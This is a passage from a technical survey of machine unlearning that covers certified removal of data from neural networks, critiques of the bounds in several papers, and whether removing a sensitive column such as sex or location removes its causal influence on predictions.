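Other work uses influence functions, but not as the update. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a model's owner has the examples to delete but no longer has the rest of the data. A common method in this case is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the loss on the unwanted examples. It can easily ruin the model because it gives every example equal weight.

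Fan and colleagues estimate how much removing each unwanted example would raise the loss on the whole unwanted set. Examples with a positive estimate receive a weight that grows with the estimate, and the rest receive none. They then run gradient ascent with these weights, recomputing them at every step. They estimate influence only in the final classification layer, which keeps the Hessian small and the problem convex. Across vision and language tasks, the method forgot as much as uniform gradient ascent and preserved on average 30% more of the model's usefulness.

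Influence estimates are better suited to this role, which only requires ordering the examples reasonably well. But gradient ascent has no term that moves the model toward the retrained one. The method also assumes that the features computed by the earlier layers stay stable when data are removed.

### A small deletion can require a new feature

That assumption can fail badly, as Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved with a small example. ("Feature" here includes patterns that a network computes from its inputs.) Suppose an owner deletes 1% of the training rows. Every row has a label y of +1 or −1 and a shortcut feature s, which is a constant times y, so s alone predicts every label. Each row also has two features z₁ and z₂ with random signs:

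| Rows | Share of data | Label | Size of z₁ and z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 99% | +1 if the signs of z₁ and z₂ agree, otherwise −1 | 0.1 |
| Deleted | 1% | −1 if the signs agree, otherwise +1 | 0.995 |

This is an XOR pattern, in which neither z₁ nor z₂ alone predicts the label but their product does. The product y z₁z₂ is always 0.01 in the retained rows and −0.99 in the deleted rows. Its average over all the data is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so the few deleted rows cancel the pattern exactly. For a deleted share ε, z₁ and z₂ have size √ε in the retained rows and √(1 − ε) in the deleted rows, and the cancellation works for any ε below one half.

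The network computes

f = as + ½(uᵀz)² − ½(vᵀz)²

where z = (z₁, z₂) and training adjusts a, u and v. With u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the last two terms equal 2z₁z₂, so the network is able to represent the XOR pattern. It starts with a = 0 and with u and v both equal to (δ, 0) for some small δ.

On the full data, the cancellation keeps u and v at their starting values and only a grows, so the network learns the shortcut but never the XOR pattern. On the retained data, nothing cancels the pattern, and u and v grow too. The shortcut still predicts every label, but the push on u and v is proportional to their size, which makes their growth compound, while the push on a doesn't depend on its size. With enough training, the XOR pattern outweighs the shortcut completely. Retraining after a 1% deletion therefore produces a network that relies on a pattern the original network never learned.

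Dolgova and colleagues then asked whether unlearning could make the same transition. Training the full-data network on random labels for the deleted rows leaves the shortcut dominant. In the long run, the shortcut's strength, measured as variance, is (1 − ε)/2ε times that of the XOR pattern, or about 50 times for a 1% deletion. Adding fine-tuning on the retained rows doesn't change this ratio. Gradient ascent reaches the same balance as the retrained network but can take nearly as long as retraining.

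The example comes without an analysis of the closed-form updates, but they can be calculated by hand. The first-order update gives u and v small second components with opposite signs, which is how the XOR pattern begins. These components are proportional to δ and to the slope of the loss, which training has already brought close to zero, so the pattern is very weak. The Newton step does not create the pattern, apart from terms that are negligible for small δ. The gradient for u is proportional to u with its two entries swapped. The Hessian also swaps the entries, so its inverse swaps them back, and the step is parallel to (δ, 0). An update that uses the original-data Hessian, which has almost no curvature in the relevant direction, does create the pattern, but it moves the weights by about 1/(2δ), or 50 if δ is 0.01.

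The example is artificial, and the theorem describes what happens as training time goes to infinity. The example still shows that unlearning can require adding something to a model as well as removing something. Corrections can have the same effect as deletions. Setting z₁ and z₂ to zero in the 1% group would also end the cancellation, and a retrained model would then begin to learn the XOR pattern.

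### Do unlearned networks recover the retrained features?

Dolgova and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs in 20 groups. They deleted one class from each group, a fifth of the data, and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining, using 20 random starting points for each.

They measured features by how a network's internal responses vary across a set of images. A discrepancy of 0 means every feature of the retrained networks has a close counterpart in the unlearned ones. They also tested whether the features were still useful for another task by freezing each network's internal layers and training a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower.

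| Network | Missing retrained features, on flowers | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original, no unlearning | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence-based update | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Of the eight methods, the influence-based update came closest to retraining on both measures. It scored well on flowers because it had barely changed the network. Its scores were almost identical to the original network's, as were its features on the deleted classes.

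Dolgova and colleagues tested relearning by training a new final layer on the retained images and half of the deleted ones, then measuring accuracy on all the deleted images. After the influence-based update, the network behaved much like the original, whose features make the forgotten classes easy to recover. Networks whose features differed more from those of the retrained networks generally also behaved less like them after relearning. This included networks produced by methods that had done well on the usual tests right after unlearning.

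Equal predictions can hide such differences because training the final layer for one step on one image changes the prediction for another in proportion to the inner product of their internal representations. Two networks that agree on every prediction but have different inner products can therefore disagree after a single step on the same example. The team also added the missing retrained features to networks from one of the methods. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a dataset of pets, while adding random features did not.

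## Guarantees proposed for models with non-convex losses

Warnecke and colleagues advised owners who need a guarantee to use logistic regression, and Guo and colleagues listed non-convex losses as unsupported. Since then, several teams have proposed certificates for neural networks. Nearly all of their proofs concern deleted rows, and whether each would also hold for a change to a column or to the labels is a separate question.

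Some of these certificates also use a weaker reference. They compare the unlearned network with the result of applying the same unlearning procedure to the retrained network, so both networks receive the same noise. A procedure that discarded the model and returned random weights would pass with ε = 0. Such a certificate therefore does not guarantee accuracy, which the owner has to measure separately.

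### Damped Newton steps

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) adapt the Newton step to negative curvature in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. During training, they confine the weights to a ball of radius R. To unlearn, they add damping a to the Hessian of the remaining data, take one Newton step, and add Gaussian noise to the result. The damping must exceed the absolute value of every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which keeps a + h_min positive, where h_min is the lowest curvature.

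Let D be the distance between the old network and the retrained one, and let M now stand for the fastest rate at which the Hessian can change. Their proof gives

‖θ_new − θ′‖ ≤ D (a + MD/2) / (a + h_min)

Both networks lie in the ball, so D is at most 2R, and the published bound follows:

‖θ_new − θ′‖ ≤ 2R (a + MR) / (a + h_min)

The term MR comes from treating the loss as quadratic, and it disappears if the loss is quadratic. The a in the numerator remains even then, and represents the part of the correction that damping suppresses. If the network has any direction of zero or negative curvature, a / (a + h_min) is at least 1, so the bound is at least D, the distance before the update. Even if all curvatures are positive, the condition on a keeps the bound above D/2.

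To account for a network's many minima, the proof allows the retrained parameters to lie on the opposite side of the ball. In a typical network, the Newton step then does not reduce the noise required.

Zhang and colleagues measured the actual distance for a convolutional network (All-CNN) trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with R = 20:

| Damping | Stated bound | Actual distance to retrained network |
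|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

Two networks in this ball are at most 40 apart, and every bound in the table is larger than that, so none of them adds any information. With damping of 10,000 the step is practically zero, so 26.17 is also the old network's distance. Weaker damping lengthened the step but did not bring the network any closer.

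The bounds stated in the table are also too low. Zhang and colleagues later corrected the term for the random batches used to estimate the inverse Hessian. With their settings, the corrected term alone exceeds 640, so the table must predate the correction.

In the main experiments, they deleted 1,000 random images from each of three training sets. The scores below are percentages (micro F1, which equals accuracy here).

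| Network and data | Deleted images: original | Deleted images: retrained | Deleted images: updated | Test images: retrained | Test images: updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| All-CNN, photographs | 88.0 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.5 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.9 |

Test accuracy changed little, but the All-CNN still recognised the deleted images almost as well as before. The update used a damping of 200, and the deleted images were 2% of the data, so the step was at most about a ten-thousandth as long as their average gradient.

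The noise was small too, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the three-layer network and 0.001 for the other two. The team chose it to preserve accuracy, then calculated the resulting guarantee and reported ε between 100 and 5,000 with δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100 the permitted factor e^ε has 44 digits, and at δ = 1 any algorithm meets the guarantee. The true values are worse, because the noise formula they used holds only for ε below 1. For the three-layer network, with noise of 0.01 and a distance of 20 (the diameter of the ball), the exact Gaussian relation gives an ε of about 2 million at δ = 0.1.

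These figures also depend on assumed constants. Zhang and colleagues set M to 1 and the lowest curvature to 0 without measuring either. For the three-layer network, they measured the size of the Hessian at about 12, although they had set the damping to 1. The step may still be sound, since the proof needs only a + h_min > 0, but nobody checked whether this condition holds.

The bound extends easily to columns and labels because it doesn't depend on how many rows changed or in what way. An owner could compute the gradient and Hessian on the corrected data and keep the same bound for one flipped label or a whole column, but the bound is equally uninformative for both.

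### Repeated steps when the data shift

Guo and Cao designed their repeated, length-limited Newton steps for data that shift, and their bound does shrink as the method runs. After T accepted steps,

‖θ_T − θ̂‖ ≤ √(2/μ) · (1 − sμ/L)^(T/2) · √(f(θ₀) − f(θ̂))

Here f is the loss on the remaining data plus a penalty on large weights, θ₀ is the old network's weights, and θ̂ is the weights that minimize f. L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes along the path, and s is a product of three settings between 0 and 1.

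The main assumption is that the penalty is strong enough to give f a curvature of at least μ throughout the region that the steps explore. This makes f strongly convex there, so the guarantee is a convex one for a neighbourhood of the old network. The proof also needs θ̂ to lie in that neighbourhood. A network retrained from scratch usually ends up somewhere else, as the warm-start gaps showed, and the certificate doesn't cover the distance between the two minima. A stronger penalty makes the curvature assumption safer but moves θ̂ away from the minimum that ordinary retraining is meant to find.

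In their tests, the method lost much less accuracy relative to retraining than the single damped step did. With equally strong shifts, the All-CNN updated by the method scored 73.6% on photographs, against 76.8% after retraining, a gap of 3.2 points. The single damped step scored 69.2%, against 78.4% after retraining, a gap of 9.2 points. On digits, the gaps were 1.4 points for the method and 4.2 points for the single damped step.

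The derivation uses only the loss on the new data, so it should carry over to corrected columns and labels. Correcting a column that mattered to the model would increase the initial excess loss f(θ₀) − f(θ̂), but more steps could make up for it. Whether the loss stays convex in the neighbourhood after such a change is untested.

### Certifying only the last layer

A simpler approach, common in practice, is to use the internal outputs of a network that someone else trained as features and fit only a linear classifier on them. Because the feature extractor is fixed, the classifier's loss is convex and the certificate of Guo and colleagues applies to the classifier. They used this set-up for the scene photographs described earlier and for film reviews. For the reviews, the features came from a language model pretrained on public text. A removal took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for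 refitting the classifier.

The certificate compares the updated classifier with one refitted on the *same* extractor. This is a fair comparison if the extractor was trained without the owner's data, since retraining would leave it unchanged. If the owner trained the extractor on those data, its weights may retain information about a deleted row, which changing the last layer cannot remove.

When there is no public extractor, one can be trained with differential privacy. If the extractor has privacy budget ε₁ and the classifier's certificate has budget ε₂, the whole network has a certificate with budget ε₁ + ε₂, and the two δ values also add up. Guo and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1 and support for ten removals. Accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 22.7% when they trained the whole network privately. A removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining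 took more than an hour and a half.

To cover ten removals, they trained the extractor with a tenth of the privacy budget. The guarantee of any differentially private model weakens as more rows change, so a private extractor is an option for correcting a few rows but not a whole column.

The certificate does not cover anything a non-private extractor learned from a column. Suppose a bank's network has a hidden unit that compares an applicant's income with the average for applicants of the same sex. The bank zeroes the sex column and updates the last layer with a valid certificate. The unit's weights still encode what the network learned from the column, but the certificate holds because the "retrained" model in the guarantee contains the same unit.

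With a public extractor, the owner can correct the column in the raw inputs, recompute the features of every row, and treat the differences as changed feature values. The convex bound then applies, and it still grows with the number of rows. Labels are the best case because a public extractor was not trained on them, so the bound for flipped labels in logistic regression applies unchanged. That bound would not have covered the image classifier in which Warnecke and colleagues updated only the final layers, because the earlier layers had already been trained on the wrong labels.

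### Noisy fine-tuning

In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on keeping data out of models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify noisy fine-tuning on the remaining data as a way to certify deep networks without estimating influence. Fine-tuning also did better in their own tests, though they added no noise. When they tried to recover a deleted class by changing the weights slightly, the fine-tuned network behaved much like a retrained one, while networks unlearned with influence functions or gradient ascent did not.

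The certified version comes from Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. They first shrink the weights, if necessary, to a length of at most R. Then they repeat the step

θ ← θ − γ (clip(g) + λθ) + ξ

where γ is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the remaining data, "clip" shortens it to at most B, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise in every weight.

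The argument for this guarantee compares two runs of the procedure, one starting from the old network and one from the retrained network. They start at most 2R apart. Both compute gradients from the same data, and each step widens the gap by at most 2γB, even if the clipped gradients point in opposite directions. The noise in each step hides part of the gap, and enough steps hide all of it. The argument does not depend on a minimum, smoothness or converged training, so it holds for networks with ReLU units.

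Without the penalty λ, T steps give an (ε, δ) certificate if the noise has variance

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (R + γBT)² / (ε²T)

The variance per step is smallest at T = R/(γB), where it equals 36γRB ln(1/δ)/ε². Adding all the noise at once takes a much larger variance, 8R² ln(1.25/δ)/ε², but the variance summed over the T steps is about 4.4 times that (for δ = 10⁻⁵). The benefit of spreading out the noise comes from the gradient steps in between, which can undo some of the harm the noise does to the model.

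Koloskova and colleagues state their result for deleted rows, but the argument requires only that both copies use the same data from the first step onward. The result therefore extends to changed labels and whole columns if both copies use the corrected data instead of the remaining rows. The formula does not include the number of changed points, so changing a whole column, such as sex, requires no more noise than changing a single cell. None of the convex bounds for columns discussed so far has this property.

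They tested it with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, deleting a random 10% of the data. The networks were small, with about 4,000 weights for digits and 20,000 for photographs. Fewer than 100 noisy steps were enough to satisfy the certificate, and they then fine-tuned the networks in the ordinary way. On photographs, the network reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs (passes over the data) and 50% after 23. Retraining took 18 and 30 epochs to reach the same levels.

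A larger test used a three-layer network on top of a public ResNet-18 and applied unlearning only to those three layers. Unlearning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy on photographs in 100 classes, compared with 34 for retraining. A differentially private network with a much weaker guarantee, ε = 50, never exceeded 20% accuracy.

### Why the guarantee saves so little

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) tested the method on a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% during the noisy steps and had not recovered after 300 steps of fine-tuning. The paper also proves that, for a fixed learning rate and this method of proof, the noise per step cannot go below a certain minimum, regardless of the number of steps. Because every weight receives this noise, each step with σ =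 0.01 and 11 million weights would add a random vector of length about 33.

They also found a more basic problem. The certificate holds for any two starting points in the ball, and one of them could be an untrained network. If "failure" means ending below some chosen accuracy, then

P(failure from an untrained start) ≤ e^ε · P(failure from the old network) + 2δ

With ε = 1, a procedure that fails 5% of the time from the old network fails at most 13.6% of the time from random weights, so the same number of steps would usually train a network from scratch. A certificate of this kind cannot guarantee both good accuracy and a large speedup over the fastest way of retraining.

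This casts doubt on where the savings in the earlier experiments came from. In one run on photographs, Koloskova and colleagues used γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, which halves the old weights at every step. After 30 steps, about a billionth of them is left under noise that is vastly larger. They attribute the quick recovery to information surviving from the old network, but at these settings almost nothing could survive. A better scale for the starting weights is a likelier explanation. (The printed noise, σ = 0.25, also doesn't fit the other settings, which require a value well above 1 for ε = 1. One of the numbers may be a misprint.)

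Dolgova and Stich respond with two changes. They divide the weights into k blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which shortens the noise vector in each step by a factor of √k. They also replace the ball's diameter with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained networks. For this estimate, they train ten pairs of networks and take a high value of the measured distances. Both networks in a pair start from the same weights and use the same order of batches, but one trains on all the data and the other trains with the deleted rows replaced by other rows.

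The results are much better. After one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was deleted, the unlearned network had a test accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for the retrained network. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46. Neither network classified any images from the deleted class correctly.

The guarantee now depends on a distance estimated from ten pairs, too few to support the failure probability of δ = 10⁻⁵ stated in the experiments. Even if the owner uses the largest of the ten distances, an eleventh pair has about a 9% chance of exceeding it. The analysis is valid for any distance supplied, and the owner can recompute ε for a finished run if the estimate turns out too low.

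The estimate is harder to obtain for columns than for deleted rows. For deletions, an owner can calibrate once for "a random 10% of the rows" and reuse the result. Calibrating for a particular column means training networks on the corrected data, each of which is already a retrained network. To avoid this retraining, the owner would have to rely on distances measured for other columns, with no assurance that the next column affects the model as little.

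### Two-layer ReLU networks

Another line of work accepts a narrow architecture in return for a precise description of what training produces. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer, trained without weight decay until they fit every label. The weights then keep growing, but their direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

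minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every row i

At such a point the weights are a sum with one term per training row:

θ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ), with every αᵢ ≥ 0

Deleting a row means subtracting its term, which a single gradient-ascent step of the right length does exactly. Melamed and colleagues prove that the result points in almost the same direction as an approximate stationary point for the remaining rows. They add no noise and prove no (ε, δ) guarantee. Retraining also leads to a stationary point, so the result satisfies a necessary condition for unlearning, but a network can have many such points and the result may not resemble the retrained network. A linear model has a unique solution, so in that case the theorem implies that the updated model is close to the retrained one.

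The proof also requires the rows to be almost perpendicular to one another. With ten rows and 100 hidden units, no inner product between two rows may exceed 0.0000025. Inner products of random rows with d features are typically about 1/√d, so random rows would need about 160 billion features to meet this limit, while the paper's experiment used ten rows with 1,000 features.

The theorem covers deleting one or more rows. For deleting a column, the formula suggests that no update is necessary. Each hidden unit's input weights are a weighted sum of the rows, so zeroing a small column in every row zeroes the matching weights and barely affects the others. This holds only because nearly perpendicular rows share almost no patterns. In the ridge example, removing one column required a large change in the weight of its proxy, but the assumption that rows are nearly perpendicular excludes correlations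 of that kind.

### Graph networks

A graph network makes predictions about nodes, which represent people or objects, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *IDEA* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats changes to features as a separate type of request. For example, a social network user may withdraw some or all of their attributes while keeping their account and connections. Among these methods, this is the closest counterpart to correcting selected cells in a table.

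In a graph neural network with k layers, changing one node's attribute can alter the loss of every node up to k connections away. If everybody has ten friends and the model has two layers, withdrawing one attribute can change the loss terms of 101 people. Dong and colleagues therefore include these neighbours in the set of changed points. For an attribute request, they then follow the same path from original to corrected points as Warnecke and colleagues.

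The certificate depends on a bound on the distance between the estimated and the actual optimal parameters, which the paper reports is tighter in practice than earlier bounds for graphs. The estimate starts from an optimum, so it has the same difficulties with multiple minima and unfinished training. Replacing a withdrawn attribute with 0 also causes the same problem as before when 0 already stands for a category.

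### The methods compared

| Method | Loss | Optimum assumed | Changes covered | Noise | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One damped Newton step | Hessian changes at a limited rate, weights in a ball | Minimum, or a small remaining gradient | Deleted rows; extends to columns and labels | Once, for at least half the ball's diameter | ResNet-18 |
| Repeated Newton steps | Strongly convex near the old network after a penalty | One minimum in that neighbourhood | Deleted rows; should extend | Once, for the remaining distance | All-CNN |
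| Last layer only | Convex in the last layer | Unique minimum | Deleted rows; labels and recomputed features with a public extractor | In the training loss | Linear layer on a ResNeXt-101 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Any | None | Deleted rows; extends to columns and labels | Every weight, every step | Three layers on a public ResNet-18 |
| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning | Any | None, but an estimated distance to retraining | Deleted rows; extends with a new estimate | One block at a time | ResNet-18 |
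| One gradient-ascent step | Logistic or exponential, two-layer ReLU network | Approximate stationary point | Deleted rows | None | Two-layer network, 1,000 features |
| Graph-network update | Node classification | Minimum | Nodes, connections, node features | Scaled to a distance bound | Graph networks of several designs |

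## Whether removing a column removes what it told the model

Most of the guarantees so far compare the updated model with one retrained on the corrected data. A bank that removes the sex column because lending decisions should not depend on sex may find that the retrained model depends on sex just as much. In 2014 Amazon built a recruiting tool whose training data came mostly from men, and the tool marked down words associated with women. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, recount that removing explicit references to gender failed because other features, such as attendance at a women's college, were correlated with gender. Amazon eventually dropped the tool.

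### Three aims

Someone who removes a column may want any of three results:

- **Retraining equivalence:** the updated model matches one retrained without the column.
- **Causal non-influence:** changing a person's value of the feature leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the change also alters other inputs.
- **Independence:** the predictions carry no information about the feature, so nobody can use them to guess it.

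*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts loan defaults from income, credit score, location and commute distance. A new policy forbids using location, but commute distance depends on where people live.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the aims differ. Suppose moving from the city to the suburbs adds 20 km to an applicant's commute. Suburban applicants also earn €10,000 more on average, but only because older people earn more and prefer the suburbs, so moving does not change anyone's income. A model retrained without location adds 0.2 percentage points of risk per kilometre of commute and subtracts 0.4 points per €1,000 of income. The table compares this model with one retrained without location or commute distance, assuming the weight on income stays the same.

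| Columns removed before retraining | Change in risk when an applicant moves to the suburbs | Average risk, suburbs minus city |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +4 points | 0 |
| Location and commute distance | 0 | −4 points |

Both models are retrained, so retraining equivalence holds exactly. If only location is removed, the effects of the suburbs' longer commutes and higher average income on the average score cancel. If the scores are also spread equally around the average in both places, nobody can guess an applicant's location from their score, but every applicant who moves to the suburbs still gets a worse score because of the longer commute. Also removing commute distance ends location's causal influence on the score, but it creates a difference between the two groups' average scores.

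### Paired interventions

CAFÉ tests for causal influence using only the model's predictions, some data and a graph that the tester supplies. The graph states which inputs depend on which others. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose two values of the feature to compare. For a binary feature these are its two values, and for a numerical one the default is the 10th and 90th percentiles.
2. Fit a small model for each input downstream of the feature.
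3. For each person in the test data, set the feature to each of the two values and recompute the downstream inputs, keeping that person's own deviation from the fitted value.
4. Ask the updated model for a prediction on both versions and take the difference.

Suppose the fitted commute is 25 km in the suburbs and 5 km in the city. A suburban applicant who travels 31 km is 6 km above the fitted value, so the city version of this applicant travels 11 km. The model's risk estimates for the two versions differ by 4 points. The residual influence is the average size of such differences:

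I = average of |M(x₁) − M(x₀)|

where M(x) is the model's prediction and x₁ and x₀ are the two versions of a person. The absolute value stops opposite effects on different people from cancelling. Opposite effects on the same person can still cancel, so the tester can also recompute one route at a time. In one of Mazhar and Galhotra's simulations, a retrained model had an effect of +0.53 along one route and −0.50 along another.

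### How much influence survives retraining

Mazhar and Galhotra first used two standard simulated networks, Insurance and ALARM, whose known mechanisms let them calculate the true influence. They applied four unlearning methods, including retraining without the column, and tested 60 updated models per network. They also tested 15 "clean" models per network, which used neither the feature nor anything downstream of it.

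| Test | Retrained models flagged (Insurance / ALARM) | All updated models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the feature, hold other inputs fixed | 0% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Guess the feature from the predictions | 13% / 7% | 27% / 12% | 33% / 13% |
| Estimate the average effect from observed data, with the same graph | 47% / 0% | 50% / 2% | 0% / 7% |
| CAFÉ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

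Retraining without the column left 84% of the feature's influence in place on the Insurance benchmark and 93% on ALARM. Tests that hold the other inputs fixed detected none of this remaining influence, because the retrained model no longer has an input for the feature.

CAFÉ's ranking of features by influence is better evidence for the method than its perfect detection. It put 92% to 93% of feature pairs in the right order, compared with at most 71% for the other tests. Detection is a weaker test because CAFÉ flags any influence above zero by default, and it detected effects as small as 0.00000002.

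Low influence also does not show that unlearning was selective. FOUL, a method based on first-order parameter updates, reduced the influence of every feature by a factor of 20 to 55. No feature has any causal influence on a model that gives everyone the same prediction, but such a model is useless. In another simulation, FOUL lowered a feature's average influence across the population by 30% but raised it from 0.07 to 0.28 in a group the feature had barely affected before.

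For real data, Mazhar and Galhotra trained models to predict income from Adult, a set of US census records. After they retrained the models without the sex column, an estimated 94% of the influence of sex remained, mainly because the "relationship" column records whether someone is a husband or a wife. For education, 32% remained in a neural network and 52% in a random forest. Also removing occupation, education's strongest proxy, lowered the neural network's figure only to 27%.

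These percentages compare the original model with the retrained one. They don't necessarily describe an effect that the original model already had through the proxies, because retraining can shift weight onto them. In the ridge example, where the kept feature took over most of the removed feature's weight, 81% of the influence survives if the kept feature is downstream of the removed one, but none survives if the dependence runs the other way, even though the data and weights are the same.

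### Who decides the causal order

For Adult, Mazhar and Galhotra supplied only an ordering of the variables: demographics, then education, family status, employment, and finally working hours and capital. They let every variable affect all later ones. This treats any difference in marriage rates between the men and women in the data as an effect of sex, even if it arose from how the sample was drawn. The 94% figure therefore depends on the ordering. Unlike the simulated networks, Adult also had no true value to compare it with.

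Adding an incorrect arrow to the graph causes false alarms. When one was added from the target to a feature that the clean models used, CAFÉ flagged 93% of those models on Insurance and 80% on ALARM. A missing arrow can hide influence, but only if no other declared route connects the feature to the prediction. Mazhar and Galhotra therefore recommend including doubtful arrows and checking them against the data when they raise an alarm. That check cannot detect an arrow that points the wrong way.

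A bank that writes its own graph has an incentive to leave arrows out, so a regulator would do better to set the ordering, or at least publish it so that others can challenge it. The regulator would also have to decide which routes are acceptable. CAFÉ counts all of them, including the route from education through occupation to income, which many people would consider legitimate. Under the Adult ordering, a model with no influence from sex could use at most the other demographic columns. It would lose education, occupation and working hours, the obvious columns for predicting income.

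### When influence and information come apart

Mazhar and Galhotra also tried to make a network that detects a lung abnormality in chest X-rays unlearn which hospital each X-ray came from. In one version of the data, the hospital determined the scanner's visual style. Removing the hospital metadata reduced the hospital's influence from 0.219 to 0.037. LEACE, a method that prevents any linear classifier from recovering a concept from a network's internal representation, still left an influence of 0.015.

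In the other version, hospital and scanner style had a common cause but neither affected the other. The hospital had no influence on the predictions once its metadata was removed. A linear classifier could still identify the hospital from the network's internal representation, scoring 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who tests only whether the information is recoverable would therefore fail a network that does not use it for its predictions.

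### Making the predictions independent

Xu and Strohmer aim to make the model's prediction Ŷ independent of the feature F. They measure dependence by the mutual information I(Ŷ; F), the average amount by which seeing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the feature. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Their relaxed definition sets separate limits on this quantity and on the loss of usefulness compared with the best available model.

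For a binary feature, the limit on mutual information also limits how well anyone can guess the feature from the prediction. If π is the share of people who have the feature and e is the error rate of the best possible guess, then

H₂(e) ≥ H₂(π) − I(Ŷ; F)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With two equally large groups, 0.01 bits of mutual information allow at most 56% correct guesses, and 0.1 bits allow 68%. Rounding the prediction or processing it in any other way cannot raise its mutual information with the feature.

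The guarantee does not protect against someone who combines the prediction with other knowledge. In the loan example, when commute distance stays in the model, the score alone does not reveal the applicant's location. But someone who also knows the applicant's income can work out the commute distance from the score and then make a good guess at the location.

A low average can also hide a large difference for a small group. Xu and Strohmer prove that the distribution of outputs in a group with population share p can differ from the overall distribution by at most

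√(I / 2p)

with I in natural units (one bit is 0.69 of these). If the leak is 0.01 bits, the approval rate of a group that makes up half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 8 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth, the limit is 19 points.

To train such a model, Xu and Strohmer add the mutual information to the loss as a penalty, with a weight that sets the balance between accuracy and independence. They also derive a solution for full independence that changes the data instead of the model. It moves each group's data to a common distribution between the groups, the Wasserstein barycentre, which requires the least total movement in squared distance. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women and their salaries have the same spread, but the men's median is €44,000 and the women's is €36,000. The method then subtracts €4,000 from every man's salary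 and adds €4,000 to every woman's.

The bank has to know each applicant's sex to make this adjustment, so it can't stop collecting that data. The prediction also depends directly on the recorded sex, because a salary of €40,000 counts as €36,000 for a man and €44,000 for a woman. Whether this violates causal non-influence again depends on the assumed graph. The adjustment cancels the effect of sex if sex causes the whole salary gap, but it creates a new effect if the gap comes from a common cause.

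### What independence costs in accuracy

A model whose predictions are independent of group must make errors whenever the true outcome rate differs between the groups. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women in the data default on their loans. An independent model must predict default for the same share q of both groups, so it gets at least |30% − q| of the men and |10% − q| of the women wrong. The two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, however informative the other columns are. When Xu and Strohmer measure usefulness as information, they leave out this loss of accuracy because they count only what the prediction contributes to forecasting outcomes within each group.

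They tested the penalty on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS (records of reoffending), bank marketing data and celebrity photographs. They plotted accuracy against the difference between the groups' average predictions. On Adult and COMPAS, the penalty gave the best trade-off of the methods compared, but a rival method based on barycentres did slightly better on the other two. Equal averages are a weaker condition than independence, because two groups can have the same average prediction but very different spreads.

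### Removing the proxies too

Kose and colleagues tested their Newton step by removing the columns most correlated with the sensitive attribute and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of columns at random. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points.

| Data | Columns removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after random removal | Gap after removing proxies |
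|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit defaults | 5 | 67.6% | 69.8% | 21.2 | 22.3 | 11.0 |
| German credit | 5 | 60.1% | 60.6% | 34.7 | 32.6 | 9.5 |
| Reoffending | 4 | 88.0% | 89.6% | 9.6 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Social network (Pokec-z) | 4 | 67.1% | 66.9% | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

Removing proxies narrowed the gap on every dataset with almost no loss of accuracy. The gap among people whose true outcome was positive also narrowed, for example from 33.5 to 7.7 points on the German credit data, but none of the gaps closed completely. In these graph models, the graph's connections also act as a proxy, because people tend to be connected to others with the same sensitive attribute.

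They support the choice of columns with a bound on the difference between the groups' average scores. For a table without network connections, it simplifies to

difference ≤ cσ‖ρ‖ / (λ₀ √(p(1 − p)))

where ρ lists the correlations of the columns with the sensitive attribute, σ is the columns' standard deviation, p is one group's share of the population, λ₀ is the regularisation per row and c limits the gradient of one row. Removing a column can only lower ‖ρ‖, so the bound never rises. The actual difference can still grow, as it does in the loan example when commute distance goes and the income difference is no longer offset. (Their printed selection rule ranks correlations with their sign. Taken literally, it would skip a column with a strong *negative* correlation, which is just as good a proxy.)

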